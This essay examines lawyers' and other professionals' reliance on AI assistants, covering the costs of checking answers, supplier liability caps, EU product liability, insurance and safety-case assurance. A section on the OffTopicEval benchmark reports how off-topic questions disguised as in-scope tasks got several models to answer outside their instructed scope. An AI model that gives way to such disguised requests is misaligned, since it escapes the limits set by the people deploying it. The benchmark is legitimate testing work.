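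People may also gradually lose the ability to recognise errors. According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, the senior judge Lord Sales considers this a greater long-term danger than the mistakes machines make. A junior lawyer who has never researched limitation law without an AI assistant may not know where exceptions usually appear.

### When a check is worth its cost

In 1947 Learned Hand, who had also decided the tugboat case, proposed a formula for negligence. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. English courts weigh similar factors without using a formula. A check catches only some errors, so the rule needs one more term. A check is worthwhile when

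p × d × L > C

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, d is the share of errors that the check catches, L is the loss from an undetected error and C is the cost of the check. Dividing by d × L gives the lowest error rate at which the check pays for itself:

p > C/(d × L)

Suppose a check costs £200 of the lawyer's time and catches 80% of errors. If an undetected error would cost £100,000, the check is worthwhile when more than 0.25% of answers are wrong. If the error would cost £2,000, the threshold is 12.5%.

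In the made-up practice, with its error rates of 2% and 40%, a lawyer with £2,000 at stake on each question should check the poorly covered answers and leave the others. But a lawyer who can't tell them apart can only go by the average error rate of 3.9%, which is below the threshold for checking, and so checks nothing. The expected loss on 100 questions is then £7,800. With a reliable signal of coverage, the lawyer would spend £1,000 checking the five poorly covered answers and reduce the expected loss to £4,600, for a total of £5,600. Checking all 100 would cost £20,000, far more than it could save.

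With £100,000 at stake, both error rates are far above 0.25%, so the lawyer should check every answer, with or without a signal. But the check misses one error in five. On a well-covered question, that leaves a 0.4% chance of losing £100,000, which is an average loss of £400, and the £200 check brings the total to £600. On a poorly covered question, the remaining chance of error is 8%, and the total is £8,200.

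Suppose the lawyer could instead ask a local lawyer on the island, at a total cost of £2,500, including the fee and the smaller risk that the local lawyer is wrong. That is much less than the £8,200 the assistant costs on an island question, but more than the £600 it costs on any other. Without a signal, the lawyer sees only the assistant's average cost of £980 a question and would use it for everything. With a signal, the lawyer would send the five island questions to the local lawyer and save £28,500 over 100 questions. The signal here determines whether to use the assistant at all, rather than whether to check its answer.

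These sums assume that a check works equally well on both kinds of question, which is generous to the assistant. An English lawyer may catch 80% of mistakes about English law but only 30% of mistakes about the island's. With £100,000 at stake, the check would still be worth doing, because the error rate needed to justify it would rise only to about 0.67%. But the rule shows only whether a check is worth doing, and this one wouldn't be nearly enough, because it would leave 28% of the island answers wrong, with an expected loss of £28,000 per island answer.

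It also helps to apply the rule separately to each kind of error. Suppose 1% of answers cite an invented case, and looking up the citation costs £10 of the lawyer's time. With £2,000 at stake, the look-up prevents an average loss of £20, so it pays for itself even when the £200 check doesn't. Once an answer has passed the look-up, the lawyer should reduce p only by the chance of an invented citation, because the chance of a missing exception hasn't changed.

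A lawyer could not use this arithmetic to justify skipping the check that *Ayinde* requires. The duty applies even when an error is unlikely, and the loss would fall first on a client who never agreed to take the risk. The arithmetic is more useful for deciding how far to go beyond the minimum, or whether a task suits the assistant.

In practice, the lawyer would also have to estimate p. When £100,000 is at stake, a rough estimate is enough to decide whether to check, because few people would claim that an assistant is wrong less than once in 400 answers. The choice between the assistant and the local lawyer is harder. The assistant with the £200 check is cheaper only if its error rate is below 11.5%, which is between the practice's average of 3.9% and the 40% for the island.

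## When the supplier is liable, and what insurers will cover

Suppose the assistant told the lawyer that the island allows six years when it allows three, and the lawyer now owes the client £100,000. The lawyer could try to recover the money from the model's supplier, or claim on professional indemnity insurance, which covers professionals against negligence claims. Premise 5 is that those who answer for the work, insure it or certify it cannot bound the risk. Suppliers have largely bounded their own risk by contract, which leaves the lawyer and the lawyer's insurer with most of the risk.

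### Why the loss stays with the professional

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which govern business use of its Claude models, make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits the customer's purpose. The customer accepts that nobody should rely on a factual claim in an output without checking it independently. Anthropic gives no warranty of accuracy. If it is liable anyway, it pays at most the customer's fees from the previous 12 months, and nothing for indirect losses such as lost profits. So a firm that pays £3,000 a year could recover at most £3,000 of the £100,000.

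For British and EU customers, disputes go to an arbitrator in Dublin under Irish law. English law lets courts strike down unreasonable limits on liability in some business contracts, but the lawyer can't count on that rule in a contract governed by Irish law.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement for businesses also makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. It has a 12-month cap on liability too, but the cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a summary by the contract-tracking site ConductAtlas, describes the same limit. For individuals outside Europe, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cap liability at 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, so someone on a free plan could recover at most $100.

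Some suppliers' terms discourage or prohibit professional use. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) tell developers not to rely on the service for medical, legal or financial advice, and ban its use in clinical practice. Microsoft's terms for Copilot describe it as "for entertainment purposes only". ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft has confirmed this wording needs updating. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* notes that business customers have different terms.

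Anthropic's *Usage Policy* permits legal and medical use under certain conditions. A qualified person must review advice on a specific legal matter before an individual receives it, and remains responsible for its accuracy. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. An English lawyer may not be qualified to review advice on the island's law. The policy exempts internal research, but not the advice that the client receives.

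Suppliers do accept one large risk. Anthropic and OpenAI both promise to cover business customers against some copyright and other intellectual property claims, and their 12-month liability caps do not apply to that promise. Anthropic's promise extends to the data it used for training. Customers can't inspect that data to check whether it infringes copyright or whether it covers the island, and they have protection only for the copyright risk.

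There is a reasonable case for dividing liability this way. The supplier doesn't know whether £200 or £2 million depends on an answer, or how carefully the customer will check it. The lawyer knows both and charges the client for taking responsibility, so the lawyer is the right person to bear the cost of an invented citation, which takes minutes to find. The case is weaker for errors caused by gaps in the model's training, because the supplier is much better placed to find those gaps.

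### Contract, negligence and misrepresentation

A contract claim requires a broken promise, and suppliers promise little about accuracy. OpenAI's business agreement warrants that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation listed the island's law among those a product searches, and the product didn't search it, the firm would have a claim, subject to the cap. A wrong answer alone probably wouldn't be enough.

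A negligence claim against the supplier is difficult because the client has lost only money. English law calls this pure economic loss when it doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. Someone who makes a careless statement is generally liable for such a loss only if they took responsibility for the statement towards the person who relied on it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the House of Lords accepted that a bank could owe such a duty when it gave a credit reference, but the claimant lost because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". A supplier will argue that its terms disclaim responsibility in the same way. The client can reply that it never agreed to those terms, but it never dealt with the supplier either, which makes it harder to show that the supplier took responsibility towards it.

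The claimant would also have to show that the supplier took less care than a reasonable developer. The claimant might cite Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong on one large factual test. A court may then ask why the supplier's model does not do the same, although recalling isolated facts is a narrower task than giving legal advice.

A misrepresentation claim is more promising when a supplier has advertised something specific. A firm can bring one if a false statement of fact persuaded it to sign the contract. For example, a firm might cite LexisNexis's advertisement for "hallucination-free" linked citations, but LexisNexis could answer that its links did lead to real documents.

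A business that offers the public a chatbot may itself be liable for the information the chatbot gives. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. A law firm whose chatbot misinformed a client would be in the same position, and would still have to seek to recover its loss from its own supplier under a contract that caps the supplier's liability.

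### The European Union's new product liability rules

Unlike these routes, product liability does not require the injured person to prove fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. They may not make their rules stricter or looser except where the Directive allows it. A model placed on the market earlier can still come under the new rules if a software update substantially modifies it. According to the legal information service DataGuidance, such an update counts as a new release. The Directive does not bind the United Kingdom, whose Consumer Protection Act 1987 derives from the 1985 law.

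The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now includes software in its definition of a product. Its recitals, the explanatory notes at the start, extend this to AI systems that customers use over the internet and treat the developer as a manufacturer. Free open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

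Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation only for certain kinds of damage, and companies cannot claim at all. The table shows how these limits apply to some wrong answers, assuming the software was defective and caused the loss.

| Wrong answer | Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too high | A patient suffers an injury | Yes |
| Beam too small | A family's home collapses | Yes |
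| Beam too small | A workshop used only for business collapses | No |
| Altered clause in a work document | The lawyer loses the original data | No |
| Wrong time limit | The client loses a £100,000 claim | No |

The last line excludes most losses from bad legal and financial advice. Lost earnings are covered if they follow from an injury, but pure economic loss does not trigger liability. Doctors, engineers and their suppliers therefore have much more reason than lawyers to study the Directive.

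A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the foreseeable uses and the needs of the intended users. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a claimant can't win just by showing that Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer errors.

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends ten times the safe dose for a child with a rare disease, and the child is injured. The family must prove that the assistant was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the assistant's reply and a reliable dosing table, the developer must disclose relevant evidence. That could include its tests on rare diseases or records of what the training data contained about the drug. The court must keep disclosure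 proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer withholds evidence it has to disclose, the court presumes the assistant was defective.

The records may still not explain the error. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, but the family might win without establishing how much the model had learned about the disease.

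The developer can't use its contract with the hospital to limit its liability to the child. The doctor's failure to check the dose doesn't reduce that liability either. The developer may argue that scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. That is difficult to argue about hallucination in general, because researchers have been publishing on it for years, but perhaps less difficult for an unexpected error about one drug.

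The Directive also covers answers that become wrong after training. A manufacturer that can still update its software remains liable if the product becomes defective because it lacks an update necessary for safety. If the safe dose of a drug changes and the model still gives the old one, the developer can't defend itself by proving that the answer was right at release.

A second European proposal would have helped more of the people who lose money through bad advice. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, with disclosure rules for high-risk systems and a presumption of causation in some cases. It could have applied to any loss that national law already recognised. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. These claims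 therefore remain under national law, without the proposed presumptions.

### Is a wrong answer a faulty product?

Even where someone is injured, the supplier may reply that the software worked and only the information was wrong. The Directive's recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from product liability. This follows a 2021 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

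American courts have made a similar distinction. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia became seriously ill, and the court refused to treat the book's contents as a product. But it contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass.

An assistant that recommends a dose resembles both. Its output is text, like the encyclopedia, but the software generates that text for one patient, and nobody at the supplier has written or approved it. The recitals also describe software as capable of causing damage through its execution. The argument for treating an error as a product defect seems stronger for a dosing tool than for a general chatbot asked about mushrooms, but courts will have to settle where the line falls.

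In the Florida case *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death. The judge let product liability claims proceed to the extent they concerned the app's design, not the ideas in its conversations. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court ruled on the decision.

### Could the missing warning be the defect?

A claimant could argue that the model is defective because it gives no warning when its training covers a request poorly, and so avoid arguing about each wrong answer. The Directive includes instructions and presentation in the test for defectiveness, and American law expressly recognises inadequate warnings as a kind of defect.

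Suppliers warn users, but the warning is the same for every request, so users can't tell from it which answers to check. A medicine's leaflet, by contrast, names the patients who should not take it. A claimant could also argue that a better warning would have changed what happened, since physicians who saw an accuracy figure and a traffic-light rating reasoned better about ChatGPT's advice than those who didn't.

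The supplier's best reply is that a specific warning could make matters worse. Suppose software in the made-up practice flags 80% of the poorly covered requests and mistakenly flags 10% of the well-covered ones. About 13% of flagged answers would be wrong, compared with about 2.4% of unflagged ones. If a lawyer who used to check nothing starts checking the flagged answers and catches 80% of the errors in them, undetected errors fall from 3.9 to about 2.5 per 100 questions. But a lawyer who used to check everything missed only about 0.8 per 100. If that lawyer starts checking only the flagged answers, undetected errors rise to about 2.5, about three times as many as before.

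The supplier can also argue that professionals already know to check a model's output, and that there is no agreed way to measure how well training covers each request. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), an American judge gave weight to general warnings when rejecting a defamation claim over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. The journalist who received the accusation had seen warnings that the output might be inaccurate. However, the case concerned a person's reputation, and the journalist had not believed the accusation.

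This reply is fairly strong for a general assistant that answers questions on any subject, but much weaker for a product marketed for diagnosing skin disease or researching the law of named countries. The supplier of such a product can test each disease or country separately and publish the results, even if it has no reliable signal for each request. If it found a 40% error rate on one disease but told hospitals only that the tool "can make mistakes", it would have difficulty defending a claim for failure to warn.

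Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Senator Cynthia Lummis' RISE Act would protect developers from many claims over errors when a professional, such as a lawyer, uses their product with a client. This would give developers a reason to disclose weaknesses, because they would have to publish information about the model and its limitations to get the protection. The professional would still be responsible for the advice and bear the loss if it was wrong.

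### Why an insurer needs a frequency

An insurer estimates how often claims will occur and how large they will be, then adds its expenses and a margin. Suppose the practice asks its assistant 1,000 questions a year, its checks catch 80% of errors, and one undetected error in 50 leads to a claim averaging £100,000. With an error rate of 3.9%, the expected annual cost is

1,000 × 0.039 × 0.2 × 0.02 × £100,000 = £15,600

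If poorly covered questions grow from 5% to 20% of the work, the error rate rises to 9.6% and the expected cost to £38,400. A premium based on the earlier figure is then far too low.

However, an insurer can write a policy without knowing which questions a model's training covers poorly. Insurers have long insured lawyers without knowing which areas of law each one misunderstands, by using the claims history of many firms and limiting how much a policy will pay. This is a good objection to premise 5, since a policy limit bounds the insurer's loss even when the insurer poorly estimates how often claims will occur, though the firm still bears any loss above the limit.

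Claims history is slow to show the risks of a new tool, because a missed time limit may come to light years after the advice, by which time the firm may have changed models several times. EPIC Law Firm Group, an insurance broker's legal practice, surveyed 13 insurers of American lawyers, and seven reported more AI-related claims over the past year (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). In earlier surveys, insurers had worried about AI but had not seen claims.

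The increase in claims is good evidence that the losses are real, but it doesn't show how often they occur. Snape also cites an industry report in which the share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, so claims could have doubled without any change in how often each user makes a costly mistake.

### When many firms make the same mistake

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because an unusually bad year for one customer then tends to coincide with ordinary years for others. Suppose n firms each have a probability p of a claim in a given year, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' claims. The standard deviation of the number of claims, which measures how much it varies from year to year, is

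√[n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)]

If an insurer covers 1,000 firms and each has a 1% chance of making a claim, it expects ten claims. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about 3. A correlation of 0.01 between firms' claims raises it to about 10. Insuring more firms doesn't remove the risk from correlation. With 100,000 firms, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the expected number of claims if the claims were independent, but nearly 100% with the same correlation.

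Language models could produce this correlation because thousands of firms use the same few models. If a model consistently gives the same wrong dose or time limit, every user who relies on it makes the same mistake, and an update can introduce a new error for all of them on the same day. Spreading customers across suppliers may not help much, because a study cited by Amoei and colleagues found that different models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled physicians' errors.

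This risk is limited in legal research, because few firms will ask about the island, and those that do will have clients with different deadlines and sums at stake. A shared error about a common drug, or in software that thousands of firms use to calculate deadlines, would be more serious for insurers.

### Exclusions and policies for AI errors

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional generative AI exclusions that insurers can add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. Another removes cover only for harms such as defamation. These exclusions matter more to a manufacturer or a shop than to the lawyer, because general liability policies usually don't cover professional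 advice anyway.

The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would apply to claims arising from almost any use of AI. A lawyer whose policy contained it could lose cover for an error because a colleague had pasted in one paragraph from an AI assistant. English solicitors have some protection, because their regulator sets minimum terms for compulsory insurance and restricts what insurers may exclude. Those terms don't apply to cover above the compulsory amount, so a firm has to check what that policy excludes.

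Other insurers sell cover for model errors. Munich Re has offered policies on AI performance since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay out when a system performs below an agreed level, which the insurer sets after assessing the system.

Whether this would help the lawyer depends on the test. Suppose the agreed level is 95% accuracy. If the parties test the assistant on the firm's actual work, its accuracy drops from 96.1% to 90.4% when island questions reach 20% of the total, which puts it below the agreed level. The insurer may object that the model hasn't deteriorated. If they test it on a fixed set of English questions, its accuracy stays at 98%, and the policy never pays for errors on island questions.

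## How an organisation can show that a model is fit for a task

An insurer must decide what to test an assistant on before it agrees to pay out when the assistant's accuracy falls below 95%. A law firm or hospital has the same problem before it relies on a model. They need assurance, which is evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use, open to outside scrutiny. Engineers have provided assurance for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and their method also works for some uses of a language model. This would be impossible if premise 5 were right and those who answer for the work, insure it or certify it couldn't bound the risk.

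### How engineers make the case

Engineers start by defining the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they have to show that the system works. They test the system within that range and monitor it in use to detect conditions outside it. They then set out the argument in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and lists cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted them. It quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. A safety case therefore doesn't show that a system is safe in general.

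Developers of self-driving cars call the conditions a car is designed to operate in its operational design domain. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, gives the example of a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather. Evidence of safety in those conditions doesn't show that the car is safe in a city or in bad weather.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on AI agents, takes a strict view of what happens at the boundary. Once a system operates outside its domain, all the guarantees that depend on the domain lapse, even if the system is physically capable of the task. In the paper's design, a monitor estimates the current state of the world, w, and calculates

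risk score = P(w is outside the operating domain)

The score determines how cautious the system should be. The final decision on whether to go ahead follows a fixed rule, because a decision that involved chance would be harder to audit.

### Where a general-purpose model doesn't fit

A general-purpose model has no envelope, since people can ask it anything. Khlaaf argues that its risks have become "intractable" to evaluate because it has too many possible applications. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by approving each aircraft design against specific requirements, and they have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle. By the same logic, the firm should ask whether an assistant is fit to answer questions about English limitation periods, rather than whether the underlying model is safe for everything else.

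Even that narrower use has unclear boundaries, because the firm has to describe in words which tasks it covers. Almost any description of English limitation work that a lawyer wrote in advance would include the standstill agreement with the unusual clause.

Testing is harder too, because the firm can't see the training data and the model's errors aren't random. Khlaaf points out that software fails systematically because of how it works, whereas hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. A model that never learned the island's ordinance may get the same question wrong every time.

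To monitor a model's use, a firm needs a way to detect unusual requests, and the available signals are least reliable where the training data includes little relevant material. Suppliers also replace their models, which leaves the firm with test results for a model it no longer uses. It can't assume that the new model is at least as good at everything. On some of the legal questions that Das and colleagues used, GPT-5 made more unsupported claims than GPT-4.

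Some researchers conclude that these models should not be used in safety-critical work. *Assured autonomy* (2025) quotes Cummings' view that generative AI is "simply too dangerous to include in safety-critical systems". It also argues that a model trained to imitate examples doesn't learn to obey hard constraints, and that average performance is least informative about the rare conditions that cause the most harm. These are strong arguments against letting a model control machinery directly. They are weaker when a person or another program can reliably reject bad output before it is acted on.

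### What a clean test proves

Suppose the firm tests its assistant on n questions drawn at random from its work, and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a model makes no errors in 300 tests, the upper bound on its error rate is 1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one error in those tests would have been more than 95%. One error in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6%.

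The bound for a rare kind of question is much weaker. If only 15 of the 300 questions concerned small jurisdictions, the bound for those is about 18%. This is compatible with the lower overall bound, because an 18% error rate on 5% of the work adds only 0.9 percentage points to the overall rate. To get the bound for small jurisdictions down to 1%, the firm would need 300 questions about them, all answered correctly, which would mean drawing about 6,000 questions at random. It could instead choose 150 questions of each kind, which would give a bound of about 2% for both if it found no errors.

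A handful of island questions would probably expose a weakness as serious as the one in the made-up practice, but showing that an error rate is low enough takes far more tests. When £100,000 depended on each answer, a £200 check was worthwhile at any error rate above 0.25%. The firm would need about 1,200 tests without an error to show that it could skip the check.

The tests also have to be independent. If the firm makes its 300 questions by rewording 30 originals ten times each, and the assistant gets all ten versions of each original right or all ten wrong, the firm effectively has only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

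Some kinds of request will not appear in the test. A kind that makes up a thousandth of the firm's work has a 74% chance of being absent from 300 random questions. The overall bound still applies to the firm's average error rate as long as the work stays the same, but the assistant could get every request of the missing kind wrong. If the firm takes on its first island client, neither bound covers that client's questions.

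Turing's method can estimate how many future questions will be of a kind that the test didn't include. If the firm sorts its 300 questions by kind, and 12 of the 300 are the only example of their kind, the estimate is about 4%. It depends on how finely the firm sorts the questions, and on someone recognising that the unusual clause makes a standstill question a different kind.

### Narrowing the task and testing the firm's own rare cases

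One remedy is to narrow the assistant's task until the firm can test it properly. The assistant might answer only questions about negligence claims in England, with a retrieval system supplying the current statute. Or it might only extract the relevant dates and the type of claim from the file, leaving an ordinary program to calculate the deadline. The firm can test that program against every rule it contains, so only the extraction needs statistical testing. The extraction could still miss the clause in the standstill agreement that cancels the pause.

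Narrowing a system makes it less useful, and somebody still has to do the work it excludes, but the firm can concentrate its tests on far fewer kinds of question.

The best test questions probably come from the firm's own files. The firm could collect closed cases with unusual facts, and near misses where the first answer turned out to be wrong. It could also change one fact in a standard case to one that reverses the answer, as the clause in the standstill agreement does. The firm should keep these questions private so they don't end up in a later model's training data.

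Old files contain only the problems someone noticed, so the firm also has to think about what else could go wrong. Khlaaf proposes going through combinations of application, users, points of entry, protected characteristics and assets to identify the hazards each could produce. In one example, a program for detecting skin cancer was trained on images that under-represent some groups. The hazard arises when a doctor uses it on a patient who isn't white, and the likely result is a missed cancer. The firm then ranks each hazard by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf offers no way to estimate likelihood for AI systems and calls this an open problem, so the list is more useful for choosing tests than for replacing them.

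When the supplier releases a new version, the firm has to run the tests again. It can save time by comparing the two versions' answers and reviewing only those that differ in substance. If 280 of 300 answers match ones a lawyer has already approved, the lawyer needs to read only the other 20.

### Refusing requests out of scope

Validating an assistant for a range of questions offers little protection if it also answers questions outside that range. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models stay within the scope set by their instructions. Lei, Gumma and colleagues wrote instructions for 21 assistants, including one that books medical appointments and one that answers banking questions, and specified what each should handle and what it should refuse.

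Each assistant received 50 questions within its scope and 3,351 off-topic questions from the MMLU exam, which were given first in their original form and then in disguise. For example, the researchers asked the appointment assistant to write 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction, then presented the same problem as part of a compliance audit of a transaction. They repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi for 20 models whose parameters are public, and tested six commercial models in English only.

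They combined the results into a single score for what they call operational safety. If A is the percentage of in-scope questions a model accepts and R is the average of its two refusal rates, then

operational safety = 2AR/(A + R)

A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero. The table shows English results for some of the models.

| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused | Score |
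|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

Lei and colleagues conclude that all the models they evaluated remain highly unsafe in this sense. That seems too harsh for the top two, which refused at least 95% of both kinds of off-topic question. Among the weaker models, even related ones behaved differently, so a firm has to test the exact model it plans to use. The reasoning version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model scored 34 and the ordinary version 72, but for a 30-billion-parameter model the reasoning version scored 89 and the ordinary version 65.

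The researchers also tried adding a reminder after each question, telling the model to focus on its original instructions. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of in-scope ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusals rose from 37% to 94%, but the share of in-scope questions it accepted fell from 97% to 57%, a drop that a firm measuring only refusals would have missed.

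Single-question tests could overstate how well an assistant keeps to its scope in ordinary use. Given instructions for a human-resources assistant, Llama 3.3 refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions when each came first in a conversation, but only 53% when it had already answered a disguised off-topic question.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The bigger problem for the lawyer is that the benchmark measures whether a model follows instructions, not what its training covers. A model that answers the fraction question fails, even if it gives the correct answer, 17/2. The off-topic questions come from a general exam, so most are easy for a person to spot. A question about the island's limitation period is much closer to the work of an assistant for English limitation law, and may be harder for the model to refuse.

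Instead of leaving this decision to the model, the firm could make users select a jurisdiction from a list and have an ordinary program block everything except England. The rule is fixed, like the final decision in the position paper's design, so clever wording can't change it. But the program would let the standstill question through, because that question is about England.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

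The system can pass a doubtful request to a person instead of refusing it. How much this helps depends on how many ordinary requests it also passes on. In the made-up practice, with £100,000 at stake on each question, sending the five island questions in every 100 to a local lawyer saved £28,500. This saving required a perfect signal of which questions to send.

If the software flags 80% of the island questions and mistakenly flags 10% of the others, it will flag four island questions and an average of 9.5 ordinary ones. If the firm sends them all to outside specialists at a total cost of £2,500 each, the saving falls to £4,750, because the assistant could have handled most of them more cheaply. If someone at the firm first checks the flagged questions and returns the ordinary ones to the assistant, the saving rises to about £22,800, minus the cost of that person's time. Recognising an island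 question is easy when it names the island, but the same person may well think the standstill agreement looks routine and send it back to the assistant.

The person also needs the knowledge and time to do better than the model. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (European Union Aviation Safety Agency [EASA], 2026) calls it "not enough" simply to place a human in the loop. EASA wants that person to have a clear and workable role, training, and a way to override the system. An English lawyer who receives the island question but has no access to the island's law can't fill that role.

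Together, these remedies could support a short safety case for an assistant that answers English limitation questions. The table lists the claims the firm would have to make.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only English questions reach the assistant | A program blocks other jurisdictions | A user may select the wrong one |
| At most 1% of its answers are wrong | 300 random questions with no errors | Unusual clauses may not appear in the sample |
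| A solicitor catches 80% of the errors | A trial in which the firm plants errors in answers | Real omissions may be harder to spot than planted errors |
| The firm notices changes | Repeated tests for each new version, and a log of errors | Some errors take years to come to light |

If the second and third claims hold, about 0.2% of answers reach clients with an error. The real figure could be higher if the assistant's remaining errors are mostly the kind that solicitors miss. An insurer who doubts the third claim can ask for a harder trial without having to form a view on language models in general. This partly answers premise 5, because the firm has bounded the risk for one narrow use. But the bound is an average, and the risk could be higher for the client with the unusual clause.

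### What regulators ask for

In the United States, some software that supports doctors' decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets this condition.

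The FDA recommends that developers identify the intended users and patients and describe the data behind the software in plain language, so that a doctor can judge whether the data represent their own patients. Developers should also report the results of validation studies, including any patient groups for whom performance is untested or varies widely. The software should flag missing or unexpected patient information.

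The lawyer would like to know something similar about the island. Following these recommendations, the maker of a hospital assistant might disclose that nobody had tested the assistant on children with a particular rare disease. But a company that builds its product on a commercial model usually can't describe the model's training data, because it hasn't seen the data. It could still describe its own tests and the medical sources that the product searches.

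Time-critical software doesn't qualify for the exemption, because doctors are unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. Software that uses ordinary records to predict a patient's future risk of heart problems can avoid regulation, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

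The exemption assumes that doctors who can review a recommendation will catch its errors. The trials with planted errors give reason to doubt this, even outside emergencies. The FDA warns of automation bias, but deals with it mainly through the limits on urgent and highly automated uses.

The EU AI Act requires evidence about the system as well. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare in the instructions, but the Act sets no general figure for that level. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy. Together, these rules come close to requiring an operating envelope.

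The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but generally not a law firm's research software. The same software could therefore have to meet these duties when a court uses it but not when a law firm does.

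Aviation guidance goes furthest in linking evidence to the conditions a model is designed for. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA describes a process called learning assurance. Developers must first define those conditions, called the operational design domain, because they determine what training data is needed and what to monitor in use. Developers must also show that they have found and corrected errors in how the model learned, and that it performs well enough on data it hasn't seen. EASA admits that current technology may not yet meet some of the paper's objectives.

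*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises the framework for offering limited guidance on how to define this domain from assumptions about a system's operation. Defining it would be especially hard for a language model. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) has extended its concept paper to more techniques and to advanced automation, and took comments on the draft until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft, reports that it covers language models but strictly limits how critical their task can be.

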